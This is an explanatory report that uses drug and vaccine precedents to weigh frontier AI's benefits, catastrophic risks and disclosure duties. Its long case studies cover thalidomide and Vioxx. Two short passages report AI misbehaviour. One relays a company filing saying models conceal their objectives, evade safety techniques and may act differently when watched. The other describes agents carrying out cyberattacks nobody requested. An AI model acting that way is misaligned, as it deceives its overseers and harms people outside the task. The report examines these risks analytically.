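# Dangerous but valuable medicines and vaccines as precedents for AI

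## Why compare AI with medicines and vaccines?

Many medicines and vaccines do great good but injure some of the people who take them. A polio vaccine can prevent paralysis in thousands of children but cause it in a few others. A painkiller that is easier on the stomach can raise the chance of a heart attack. For about seventy years, governments, courts and drug companies have had to decide whether to sell such products freely, sell them only to certain patients, suspend them, withdraw them, or keep them in use and compensate the people they hurt. Those decisions offer precedents for frontier AI, a newer product that also combines large promised benefits with serious danger. The term "frontier AI" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and to the companies that build them.

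The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, has collected proposals going back to 2017 for an "FDA for AI", named after the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a drug may go on sale. Andrew Tutt, who wrote one of the proposals, likened complex drugs to "black-box" algorithms, whose inner workings outsiders cannot inspect. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson objected that such licensing would bring technological stagnation. Approval regulation, in which a regulator can block a product's release based on the maker's test results, is only one part of the history of medicines and vaccines, so a reader who rejects it for AI can still learn from the rest.

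This report includes vaccines as well as medicines because the benefits and harms of a vaccine can fall on different people. A patient who takes a painkiller accepts a risk for her own relief, whereas health services give vaccines to healthy people, many of them infants who cannot consent, and part of the benefit goes to neighbours who were never vaccinated. With AI, benefits and harms could fall on different people on a far larger scale, since someone who has never used a chatbot could still die in an epidemic caused by a pathogen that someone else designed with one.

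### Why not tobacco or asbestos?

Tobacco and asbestos are the more familiar examples of industries that sold something deadly. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Less than a month later, according to the science magazine Nautilus, leaked documents revealed that the industry had known for decades that its products could kill and had acknowledged that they were addictive. Dozens of states sued, and in 1998 the four largest companies agreed to stop marketing to the young, release secret documents and make yearly payments that continue today. Similarly, in 1935 executives of two American asbestos firms agreed by letter that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better. Both industries are usually accused of hiding the harm, and once it was public there was little benefit to weigh against it. Smokers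 who quit lose a pleasure, but much of it is relief from a craving that cigarettes create. Asbestos is a harder case because it did stop fires, but builders could eventually use other materials. AI may fit this pattern less well, because its benefits could be large and hard to get in any other way, and because its makers talk about the danger in public. A polio vaccine is a closer match, because even if its maker knew of a risk, people would still have to decide whether the benefits justified using it.

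### What AI makers promise and what they fear

The promised benefits of AI are very large. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading frontier AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. Anthropic writes on the web page for its share offering that such gains could come if people manage the technology well.

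These are forecasts, and medicine requires stronger evidence. Before American doctors began mass vaccination with Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in 1955, researchers had tested it in a field trial with about 1.8 million children and measured how many cases it prevented. Nobody has measured the cures that AI may bring. AI's present value is easier to see. Anthropic reports $17.0 billion of revenue for the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times its revenue a year earlier. But revenue shows only that customers want a product, and they also buy harmful products such as cigarettes.

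The same companies describe catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of irreversible harm that could kill a great many people or end civilisation. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that advanced AI without enough safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Associated Press). The company described people using models to build chemical weapons, and systems that act harmfully on their own and at scale. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said the harm from one catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. The article also gives Amodei's estimate that the probability of AI destroying humanity is between 10% and 25%.

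Other insiders give similar figures. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, while stressing that current models pose little risk.

Some commentators suspect that companies talk this way to advertise their products' power. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere and widespread,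 but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. The survey's percentages are informed guesses about an event that has never happened, whereas a drug regulator's figure of "1 in 10,000" usually comes from counting patients.

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how carefully companies build it and how well societies govern them, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". Drug makers could make a similar argument about dose, purity and choice of patient. Amodei's argument leaves open who should judge whether companies are careful enough. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company's legal form obliges it to weigh its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public benefit. The company itself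 decides how to balance them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

### Weighing good against harm

The risk-benefit balance compares a product's expected good with its expected harm for a stated group of people. The group must be stated because the answer can differ between groups. Thalidomide, a sedative from the 1950s, causes severe injuries to embryos, but doctors now prescribe it for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. AI raises a difficulty that most drugs do not, because a catastrophic risk from AI would apply to everyone. Some people argue that a large enough expected benefit justifies even that risk.

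Residual risk is the harm that a properly made and tested product can still cause when people use it as directed. Oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that very rarely regains the ability to cause paralysis, and careful manufacturing cannot prevent this. By contrast, some batches of the polio vaccine that Cutter Laboratories shipped in 1955 were dangerous because they contained live virus that the manufacturing process should have killed. Amodei writes that with AI too, "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but that the right choices can make them very small.

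A safety signal consists of reports or data suggesting that a product causes a harm, before anyone has established that it does. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) describes how signals can exaggerate a harm or hide it. Doctors tend to prescribe COX-2 inhibitors, the class of painkiller that includes Vioxx, to patients who are already prone to stomach bleeding, so bleeding can look like an effect of the drug when it comes from the risk that led doctors to prescribe it. Inconsistent diagnosis usually has the opposite effect. If doctors apply inconsistent criteria for liver damage to users and non-users alike, the two groups look more similar than they are, and a real harm can be missed. Regulators often have to act on a signal before they know whether it overstates or understates the harm.

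Amodei treats one AI incident in much this way in his first essay. In what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Nobody was hurt and the damage was slight. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

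Absolute risk and relative risk describe the same harm in two ways. Suppose a disease strikes 1 in a million people who do not take a drug and 3 in a million who do. The relative risk is 3, and the absolute increase is 2 extra cases per million users. If the drug instead tripled the risk of a disease that strikes 1 person in 100, the relative risk would still be 3, but there would be 2 extra cases per 100 users. Anyone deciding whether to use the drug needs the absolute figure.

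Relative risk is more useful after the event, for deciding whether the drug caused a particular person's illness. If the relative risk is R, the drug accounts for (R − 1)/R of the cases among its users. When R is above 2, that share is more than half, so the drug is more likely than not to have caused a given user's illness. Hammad and colleagues cite a review of 31 lawsuits over toxic products, which found that judges were referring to this threshold more often, though not yet widely.

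### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose a company gives a new vaccine to 3,000 people and none of them suffers a particular injury. The true rate of injury may still be above zero. If the rate is p, each person avoids the injury with probability 1 − p, and all n people avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out only rates that would produce no injuries less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the highest rate they can't rule out is about 3/n.

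If an adverse event occurs in none of the n people studied, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, or 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 people. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) urged every surgeon to learn this "rule of three", which it took from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

Trials can easily miss rarer harms. An injury that strikes 1 person in 10,000 would not appear in about three out of four trials of 3,000 people. Researchers would need about 30,000 volunteers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If health services then gave the vaccine to 10 million people, about 1,000 of them would suffer the injury.

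Seeing a case does not prove that the medicine caused it either, because people also fall ill for other reasons. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study designed to follow 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in such a group, so they added a comparison group of similar size.

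The rule also assumes that investigators would have noticed every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool the results of many studies, therefore says that readers who see the phrase "no serious adverse effects were seen" should ask how thoroughly anyone looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A six-month trial of any size will miss a cancer that takes ten years to develop.

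The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not a best guess, and people who use it as an estimate can be too cautious. Statisticians who want an estimate often start from an assumption about which rates were plausible beforehand. After 3,000 clean results, two standard "neutral" assumptions give different estimates, about 1 in 3,000 and about 1 in 6,000. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, advise using whatever is already known, such as the record of similar drugs, and write that "it is better to be candid than conservative". A health ministry that treated the upper limit as the expected rate might reject a vaccine that would save more people than it injured.

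Only part of this arithmetic carries over to AI. Testers who run a model 3,000 times and see no dangerous act can conclude that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 under the test conditions, but users will send a popular model far more than 3,000 requests. Unlike a vaccine, a model might also behave differently when it is being watched. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. The problem is deeper for catastrophic risk, because the rule needs n trials of the same product and Hubinger is worried about future systems far more capable than today's. A clean record for current models can't establish how often those systems would act dangerously.

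### The disclosure question

People have condemned, defended and regretted all of the products in the table below, often for several reasons at once. It helps to sort these judgments by asking whether each would still hold if the maker had disclosed everything immediately. If so, the judgment is about whether the product's benefits outweighed its harms. Otherwise, it is about concealment: the firm did wrong by hiding or misreporting a danger, whether or not the product was worth having.

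Suppose a headache pill destroys the liver of 1 user in 5,000, and the company that makes it hides the finding. A critic who would have accepted the pill with an honest warning is objecting to the concealment. Another critic may think nobody should sell such a pill while safer ones exist, which is an objection to its balance of risks and benefits. In some cases both objections apply, because concealment can make that balance worse. This would happen if heavy drinkers suffered most of the liver damage and an honest warning would have led doctors to keep the pill from them.

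Asking whether a judgment against a firm would stand after full disclosure is less useful when the firm never looked for the danger, since it had nothing to disclose. The judgment would still stand, but the complaint may be more about the firm's carelessness than about its product.

Current criticism of AI companies divides in the same way. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", a complaint that disclosure could not answer. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in Current Affairs, makes the same kind of objection in its title. Two critics of Anthropic's share filing object instead to what the company disclosed. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company wrote at length about dangers to shareholders and little about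 dangers to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down. This charge also concerns disclosure, but it is less serious than the one against the tobacco companies because Anthropic had announced the danger in public.

The dates in the table are those of first sale or first wide use.

| Product | Date | Main benefit | Main harm | What makers and authorities did |
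|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter's polio vaccine | 1955 | Protection against paralytic polio | Live virus in some batches paralysed about 200 people and killed 10 | Cutter recalled it; the US government briefly halted polio vaccination and tightened testing |
| Thalidomide | 1957 | Sleep and relief from nausea; later, treatment of a leprosy complication and of myeloma | Severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies | Makers withdrew it from late 1961; US regulators allowed restricted sale from 1998 |
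| Oral polio vaccine | Early 1960s | Cheap protection that also slows the spread of polio | Paralysis after roughly 1 in 2–3 million doses | Many countries kept it; the US moved fully to an injected vaccine in 2000 |
| RotaShield | 1998 | Protection of infants against severe rotavirus diarrhoea | A bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants | US authorities suspended its use in 1999 and the maker withdrew it |
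| Vioxx | 1999 | Pain relief with fewer stomach bleeds | Heart attacks and strokes | Merck, its maker, withdrew it in 2004 |
| COVID-19 vaccines | 2020 | Protection against severe illness and death | Rare blood clots with some vaccines, rare heart inflammation with others | Some countries paused or age-limited particular vaccines; mass vaccination went on |

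## What did the makers of thalidomide know, and what did they hide?

Chemie Grünenthal, a family-run West German company that made penicillin, began selling thalidomide in late 1957 as a sedative called Contergan. Germans could buy it without a prescription. Its great attraction was safety. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, could kill people who took too many, and Grünenthal's scientists reported that they could not find a dose of thalidomide that would kill a mouse.

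The evidence behind that report was poor. According to Ruthenberg's *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (2016), the company measured sleepiness by hanging a cage of eight mice on a spring, so that their movements dipped a wire into acid and produced hydrogen. Researchers counted the mice as asleep when the gas fell by half, which could happen while all of them were awake. The finding on poisoning was also flawed. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* points out that the company never measured how much of it reached the animals' blood. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, the British firm that sold the drug under licence, suspected that the mice had failed to absorb it. He later found that a finely ground version in sugar solution was highly toxic to them, shortly after Grünenthal had started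 selling such a syrup as safe for children.

The company sent recommendations to about 50,000 doctors and pharmacists, and by 1960 Contergan brought in almost half of its revenue. Thalidomide also relieved nausea, but nobody had given it to a pregnant animal. According to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, companies sold it in 46 countries and gave doctors free samples for patients with morning sickness. *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* adds that the marketing deliberately left the impression that pregnant women could take it safely.

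### The nerve damage

From April 1959, doctors and pharmacists told Grünenthal's representatives about patients with cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. In October, a neurologist named Voss asked the company whether Contergan could be poisoning the nerves of three patients who had taken it for a year. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice", which was false according to Botting's chronology.

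In an internal document of 14 April 1960, Heinrich Mückter, who ran Grünenthal's research, wrote that reports of side effects were increasing and that some doctors wanted Contergan put on prescription. He wrote that the company had to do everything it could to prevent a prescription requirement, because so much of its turnover came from over-the-counter sales. Company representatives also tried to persuade another neurologist, Frenkel, to withdraw or delay a paper on 20 patients with nerve damage. He refused, but the paper did not appear until May 1961. By the end of that month there were at least 1,300 known cases, and Grünenthal was seeking the prescription rule it had resisted. Time, reporting from the company's later criminal trial, put the number of adults with permanent nerve injury at about 5,000.

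### The birth defects

The first child known to have been injured by thalidomide was a girl born without ears at Christmas 1956, ten months before the drug went on sale as Contergan. Her father worked for Grünenthal and had brought tablets home for his pregnant wife. Nobody linked the tablets to the girl's injury. Over the next few years German doctors began to see babies with phocomelia, a condition in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing. One paediatrician, Wiedemann, had seen four children with limb deformities in all of the 1950s. In 1961 he reported 13 in ten months, a rate about forty times higher.

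German doctors took a long time to find the cause of the birth defects. In August 1961 the paediatrician Weicker noticed that 5 of 20 case histories mentioned Contergan, but he dropped the idea because someone had wrongly told him that Americans used the drug widely and had no such birth defects. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, went from family to family asking what the mothers had taken. On 15 November he telephoned Mückter, who would not admit knowing of any reports of side effects. Ruthenberg calls this plain lying. A Sunday newspaper published Lenz's suspicion on 26 November, and Contergan left the German market the next day.

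Between early May and early June 1961, the Sydney obstetrician William McBride saw three babies with similar limb malformations at a hospital where he had never seen such a case before. Thalidomide was the only drug in all three mothers' notes, and the hospital stopped using it that month. McBride also reported the cases to Distillers' Australian representatives, but his report did not reach the London office until 21 November. Distillers withdrew the drug on 2 December.

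McBride then wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5% of all babies have some abnormality. That is a relative risk of about 13, which would make the drug responsible for more than nine in ten of the abnormalities among exposed babies. His figures came from one doctor's practice and are rough. Even so, they indicate a harm far more common than the rare ones that trials of 3,000 people miss. The makers missed it because they had not looked for it. If one exposed pregnancy in five ends in severe injury, following just 14 such pregnancies gives a better than 95% chance of seeing a case.

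Some experts still doubted the link in the spring of 1962, since some mothers who took thalidomide had healthy babies and some mothers of injured babies denied taking it. Researchers later explained that the drug does its damage only during a few weeks of early pregnancy, and that people had taken it unknowingly in other remedies, including a flu medicine. Births of injured children also fell sharply after the withdrawal.

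The usual estimate is about 10,000 injured children worldwide, roughly half of them in West Germany. DW notes that East Germany, which never approved the drug, had almost none. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* treats 10,000 as a minimum and adds that many more died in the womb. Ruthenberg suggests that perhaps five times as many died, but this is a guess, because nobody counted the miscarriages and nobody knows how many women took the drug. The number of survivors is also disputed. Weingartner (2026), in *The U.S. has more thalidomide survivors than the government admits*, reports on Americans who are still asking their government to recognise them.

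### Kelsey's review and the American "trials"

Americans were among the injured even though the FDA never approved thalidomide. A 1938 law required a company to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, though not that it worked. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Richardson-Merrell, the American licensee, applied in September 1960. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined a staff of seven full-time and four part-time reviewers.

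UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that Merrell's application offered testimonials instead of clinical data. Kelsey's husband, also a pharmacologist, remarked that no other substance could be said to have no lethal dose. When the 60 days for review ran out, she asked for better evidence, and she later rejected a second set of studies as flawed. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) stresses that at this stage she thought Merrell had failed to show thalidomide was safe, not that the drug was dangerous. Under the 1938 law, that failure was enough reason to withhold approval.

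In February 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, who had seen nerve damage in four long-term users. She began asking for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell had none that satisfied her, and it gave up the application in March 1962, after the European withdrawals. Ruthenberg calls the result partly lucky, since Kelsey could not have known what thalidomide did to embryos. That is fair, but she was right to treat one undisclosed harm as a reason to ask about others. Later in 1962, Congress wrote a stricter standard of proof into law.

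Her refusal did not keep the drug from patients. The 1938 law let a company give an unapproved drug to doctors for testing without the FDA's permission, and Merrell used this to build a market. In an interview with Iowa Public Radio (2023), the writer Jennifer Vanderbes said the company told selected doctors that approval was imminent and that the drug was so safe they didn't need to collect data. The doctors gave it to patients for headaches, indigestion and morning sickness, often without saying what it was. A company can avoid an approval rule if it can call mass distribution a trial, and a rule for AI models would have the same weakness if it exempted "previews" or "tests" without limiting their size.

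Merrell also manufactured evidence. Ray Nulsen, an obstetrician in Cincinnati, published an article that Merrell's medical director had written about thalidomide for sleeplessness in late pregnancy, when the drug no longer deforms the embryo. According to Ruthenberg, Nulsen must also have given the drug to women earlier in pregnancy, and he delivered more than a dozen malformed or stillborn babies. If he had kept an honest record of his patients, he might have been the first to discover the danger. When news of the danger came from Europe, Merrell made what Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* calls a "half-hearted attempt" to contact some of the doctors who held its samples.

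### The trial, the settlements and the apologies

No court ruled on Grünenthal's guilt. In May 1968 seven of its executives went on trial at Alsdorf, near Aachen, on charges that included negligent homicide and wilful bodily injury. Prosecutors had collected 70,000 pages of evidence and set out to prove first that thalidomide had caused the injuries, then that the executives were to blame. In April 1970 the company agreed to pay the injured children's families 100 million marks. That December the court ended the case without a verdict. It accepted that the drug had caused the injuries, but it held that each defendant's guilt was minor and that the public had no interest in continuing. Jungle World reports that the law firm of the state's justice minister, who had ultimate authority over the prosecution, had taken part in Grünenthal's defence. The outcome is therefore weak evidence that the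 company was innocent, and its own letters and memos are a better guide to what it did.

British families never got a ruling on negligence either. Distillers offered them £3.25 million on condition that every family signed and kept the terms confidential. Six families refused, according to the Wellcome Collection. David Mason, one of the fathers who refused, lost legal guardianship of his daughter as a result and had to win it back on appeal. *Sixty years on* (Jarrett, 2021) credits a *Sunday Times* campaign that began in 1972 with a tenfold rise in the compensation.

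More documents emerged in 2012 through a lawsuit led by Lynette Rowe, an Australian born without arms or legs. Her lawyers alleged that doctors had warned Grünenthal of birth defects while the drug was on sale. The Taipei Times (2012) reported that they also alleged that up to ten Grünenthal employees had children with birth defects after taking thalidomide between 1959 and 1961, and that the company's own lawyers told it in 1961 that it had been negligent. If this is right, Grünenthal concealed the birth defects as well as the nerve damage. But no judge tested the allegations. Distillers and its successor Diageo settled with Rowe, while Grünenthal refused to.

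Grünenthal first apologised in August 2012. Its chief executive, Harald Stock, asked survivors to see the company's "long silence as a sign of the shock that your fate caused in us", according to a translation quoted in the Foundation for Biomedical Research's *Here's What Thalidomide Taught Us About the Importance of Thorough Drug Testing*. Survivors and families widely rejected the apology. The company still maintained that its testing had met the standards of the 1950s. In November 2023 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, apologised in parliament for the government's failure to protect the public.

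### Was testing in pregnancy standard?

Grünenthal's defence has some support. Ruthenberg argues that no regulator or manufacturer then asked for tests for birth defects, and that nobody would have known which animal to use. He concludes that the injury to embryos was an accident, but that the company's misreporting of side effects was inexcusable.

Botting replies with the example of meprobamate, a rival sedative. By 1954 its developers had fed it to rats for about twelve weeks, mated them and examined the young. Botting and Jarrett, who uses the same example, both defend animal research, so they have a reason to make such tests look decisive. One company's study does not show that such tests were standard, and a similar rat study of thalidomide might not have settled the matter. Somers produced deformed rabbits with thalidomide within five months of its withdrawal, but rats more often reabsorb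 damaged embryos, so researchers might have seen only smaller litters, though that would still have been a warning.

The company's advertising makes its failure to test thalidomide in pregnancy look worse. If it had told doctors "we have not studied this in pregnancy", it could have defended itself by pointing to the customs of the time. But encouraging pregnant women to rely on a drug that nobody had tested in pregnancy was wrong by the standards of any decade. The same applies to frontier AI, where testing methods are also immature. A company may truthfully say that no standard test exists for some danger, but it can't then assure its customers that the danger is absent.

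### If Grünenthal had hidden nothing

If the company had published every report of nerve damage from April 1959 onwards, doctors would probably have prescribed the drug more cautiously, and someone in Europe might have asked about pregnancy, as Kelsey did. Many children would have escaped injury, but not all. In Sweden, where thalidomide was available only on prescription from the start, it still injured more than 100 children.

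Now suppose that everyone had also known about the birth defects. A pregnant woman would have been weighing better sleep or less nausea against roughly a one-in-five chance of a severely injured child, when she could have taken another sedative or none. For her, the drug's risks would have outweighed its benefits even if its makers had hidden nothing and put a warning on the label.

The answer is less clear for an elderly man who needed a few nights' sleep and might otherwise have overdosed on barbiturates. Nerve damage mostly followed months of use, and an overdose of thalidomide was probably less likely to kill him. Doctors now prescribe the drug for much stronger reasons, under strict controls. Those controls didn't exist in 1957, and tablets bought for one person could easily reach another, as they had in the home of the Grünenthal employee whose daughter was born without ears.

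## Was Vioxx condemned for its risks or for what Merck said about them?

Merck, one of the largest American drug companies, tested Vioxx far more thoroughly than Grünenthal had tested thalidomide. It ran trials in thousands of patients, and one of them produced the evidence that ended the drug's sale. Critics therefore rarely accuse Merck of testing Vioxx too little. They disagree about whether it reported its findings honestly and whether the drug was worth having once people knew its risks.

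Vioxx is the brand name of rofecoxib, which the FDA approved in 1999 for osteoarthritis and short-term pain. It was expected to be easier on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory painkillers (NSAIDs) such as ibuprofen and naproxen, which can cause ulcers and bleeding. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, cite an estimate that these complications put more than 100,000 Americans in hospital each year and kill 16,500. A painkiller that prevented half of these cases could save thousands of lives.

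### How sparing the stomach could harm the heart

NSAIDs work by blocking an enzyme called cyclooxygenase, which comes in two forms. COX-1 is always active. It helps maintain the stomach lining, and it lets platelets, the blood cells that form clots, make thromboxane, which makes them clump and narrows arteries. COX-2 appears mainly at sites of inflammation, where it produces substances that cause pain and swelling. Older NSAIDs block both forms. Merck designed rofecoxib to block only COX-2, so that it would relieve pain without harming the stomach lining.

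But COX-2 is also the body's main source of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and keeps platelets from clumping. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) explain in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that blocking only COX-2 may lower prostacyclin without lowering thromboxane, which would make clotting more likely.

This explanation may be incomplete. If it were complete, adding low-dose aspirin, which blocks COX-1, should remove the danger. In *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), found no such effect in several trials that allowed the comparison. Rofecoxib also raised blood pressure, but when Bresalier's team adjusted for this, the extra risk of clotting barely changed.

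### Fewer bleeds, more heart attacks

In January 1999 Merck began a trial called VIGOR to find out whether rofecoxib prevented serious stomach trouble. Doctors at 301 centres in 22 countries enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day and half took a standard dose of naproxen, for a median of nine months. Merck chose a rofecoxib dose twice the highest that the FDA had approved for long-term use, to test the drug's effects on the stomach in a worst case.

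Rofecoxib and naproxen relieved arthritis equally well, but rofecoxib was much easier on the stomach. Patients taking it had 2.1 confirmed ulcers, bleeds or similar events per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 for naproxen. (A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.) For the most dangerous events, such as severe bleeding or a hole in the stomach wall, the rates were 0.6 for rofecoxib and 1.4 for naproxen. Treating about 41 patients for a year with rofecoxib instead of naproxen would prevent one stomach event of any kind.

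Heart attacks were more common in the rofecoxib group (0.4%) than in the naproxen group (0.1%). Bombardier and colleagues published both figures in November 2000, so Merck did not hide the difference itself. But their paper described it as a reduction with naproxen, not an increase with rofecoxib. According to the history *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, they suggested that naproxen protected the heart much as aspirin does.

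That idea was reasonable to consider. Naproxen does stop platelets from clumping, and VIGOR had no placebo group to show which drug was responsible. Merck's later submission to the regulator, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), also cited experiments on clotting in monkeys' arteries and pooled trials in which rofecoxib patients had no more heart trouble than patients taking a placebo or NSAIDs other than naproxen.

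For Merck's theory to be right, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in five heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third among people at high risk. *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events* (2006) describes a later trial in which 2,528 people aged 70 or over took naproxen, a placebo or celecoxib, the COX-2 inhibitor sold as Celebrex. In the preliminary results that Jenkins and Seligman saw, the naproxen group had the most deaths, heart attacks and strokes. The trial gave Merck's theory no support, though it was a weak test because the naproxen dose was less than half of VIGOR's.

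The VIGOR paper's wording affected how doctors could read its result. Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, summarised the trial for American family doctors. He concluded that, since both drugs worked equally well, "it comes down to economics", meaning whether fewer bleeds were worth the higher price. A doctor who thought that rofecoxib caused heart attacks would also have had to weigh that risk.

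### The polyp trial

The evidence that ended sales of rofecoxib (Vioxx) came from APPROVe, a trial of whether taking the drug for three years would stop polyps from growing back in the large bowel. Its 2,586 volunteers took either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, the highest recommended long-term dose, or a placebo. Because the comparison was with a placebo, a rival drug's protective effect could not explain the difference between the two groups.

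Forty-six people in the rofecoxib (Vioxx) group had a confirmed clotting event, such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 26 in the placebo group. The rates were 1.50 events per 100 patient-years on the drug and 0.78 on placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. Ten people died in each group. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004.

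The table below gives the results of both trials as events per 1,000 patients treated for a year. VIGOR's rates of serious clotting come from Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study*, and its count of heart attacks includes three that its authors left out of the published paper.

| Trial and event | Rofecoxib | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR (50 mg, against naproxen): all confirmed stomach events | 21 | 45 | 24 fewer |
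| VIGOR: the most dangerous stomach events | 6 | 14 | 8 fewer |
| VIGOR: serious clotting events | 17 | 7 | 10 more |
| VIGOR: heart attacks | 7.4 | 1.5 | 6 more |
| APPROVe (25 mg, against placebo): confirmed clotting events | 15 | 8 | 7 more |
| APPROVe: heart attacks | 6.9 | 2.7 | 4 more |

If 1,000 people like the APPROVe volunteers, whose average age was 59, take 25 mg of Vioxx a day for a year, about 15 will have a clotting event. About 8 would have had one without the drug, so it harms about 7 of them, or 1 in 139. The added risk depends heavily on the risk a person already has. Vioxx would add almost 3 in 100 to the yearly risk of a man who already faces 3 in 100, and almost nothing to that of a healthy teenager with arthritis.

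In court, an injured patient has to prove that the drug more likely than not caused the injury. The relative risk of 1.92 in APPROVe fell just short of that standard. By the formula (R − 1)/R, it means rofecoxib caused 48% of the clotting events among people who took it in the trial. But the true relative risk could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.19 to 3.11, which would put the drug's share anywhere from 16% to 68%.

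Merck stressed that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months of use. In the first 18 months of APPROVe, the rofecoxib group had 22 events and the placebo group had 20. Afterwards they had 24 and 6. But the groups diverged mostly because the placebo group's event rate fell by two-thirds, while the rofecoxib group's rose only modestly. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis, included at least a year of follow-up after treatment stopped. It reported that the relative risk did not change substantially over time and that the data were compatible with an early increase. In VIGOR, which tested a higher dose, the groups began to separate after about two months. Merck's account therefore gives little assurance that taking Vioxx for less than 18 months was safe.

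### What Merck left out

The VIGOR paper left out three heart attacks, all in patients taking rofecoxib (Vioxx). Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the paper, first noticed them in 2001 in data that the FDA had made public. They assumed that the heart attacks had happened too late to include. Lawyers suing Merck then obtained a company memo dated 5 July 2000, which indicated that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the heart attacks four and a half months before publication, with time to revise it. The editors' *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) adds that someone deleted other data on heart problems from the manuscript two days before its submission.

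Including the missing cases raised the count from 17 heart attacks against 4 to 20 against 4, and the relative risk from 4.25 to 5, which is not a large change. The omission mattered more for patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, among whom the paper had reported no significant difference between the two drugs. Their relative risk rose from 2.25 to 3, although with so few events even the corrected figure could have been due to chance.

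Thomas Schnitzer, who co-wrote the paper, defended it in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006). He said that the investigators outside Merck learned of the additional events only six months after publication, and that they arguably did not need to know, because the events fell outside the predefined study. A 2007 *British Medical Journal* article by the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz and colleagues weakens this defence. It pointed out that VIGOR stopped counting heart problems about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems, so the extra month could add to the drug's measured benefit but not to its measured harm. The VIGOR paper did not tell readers about this difference. Krumholz and some of his co-authors had worked as consultants for people suing Merck.

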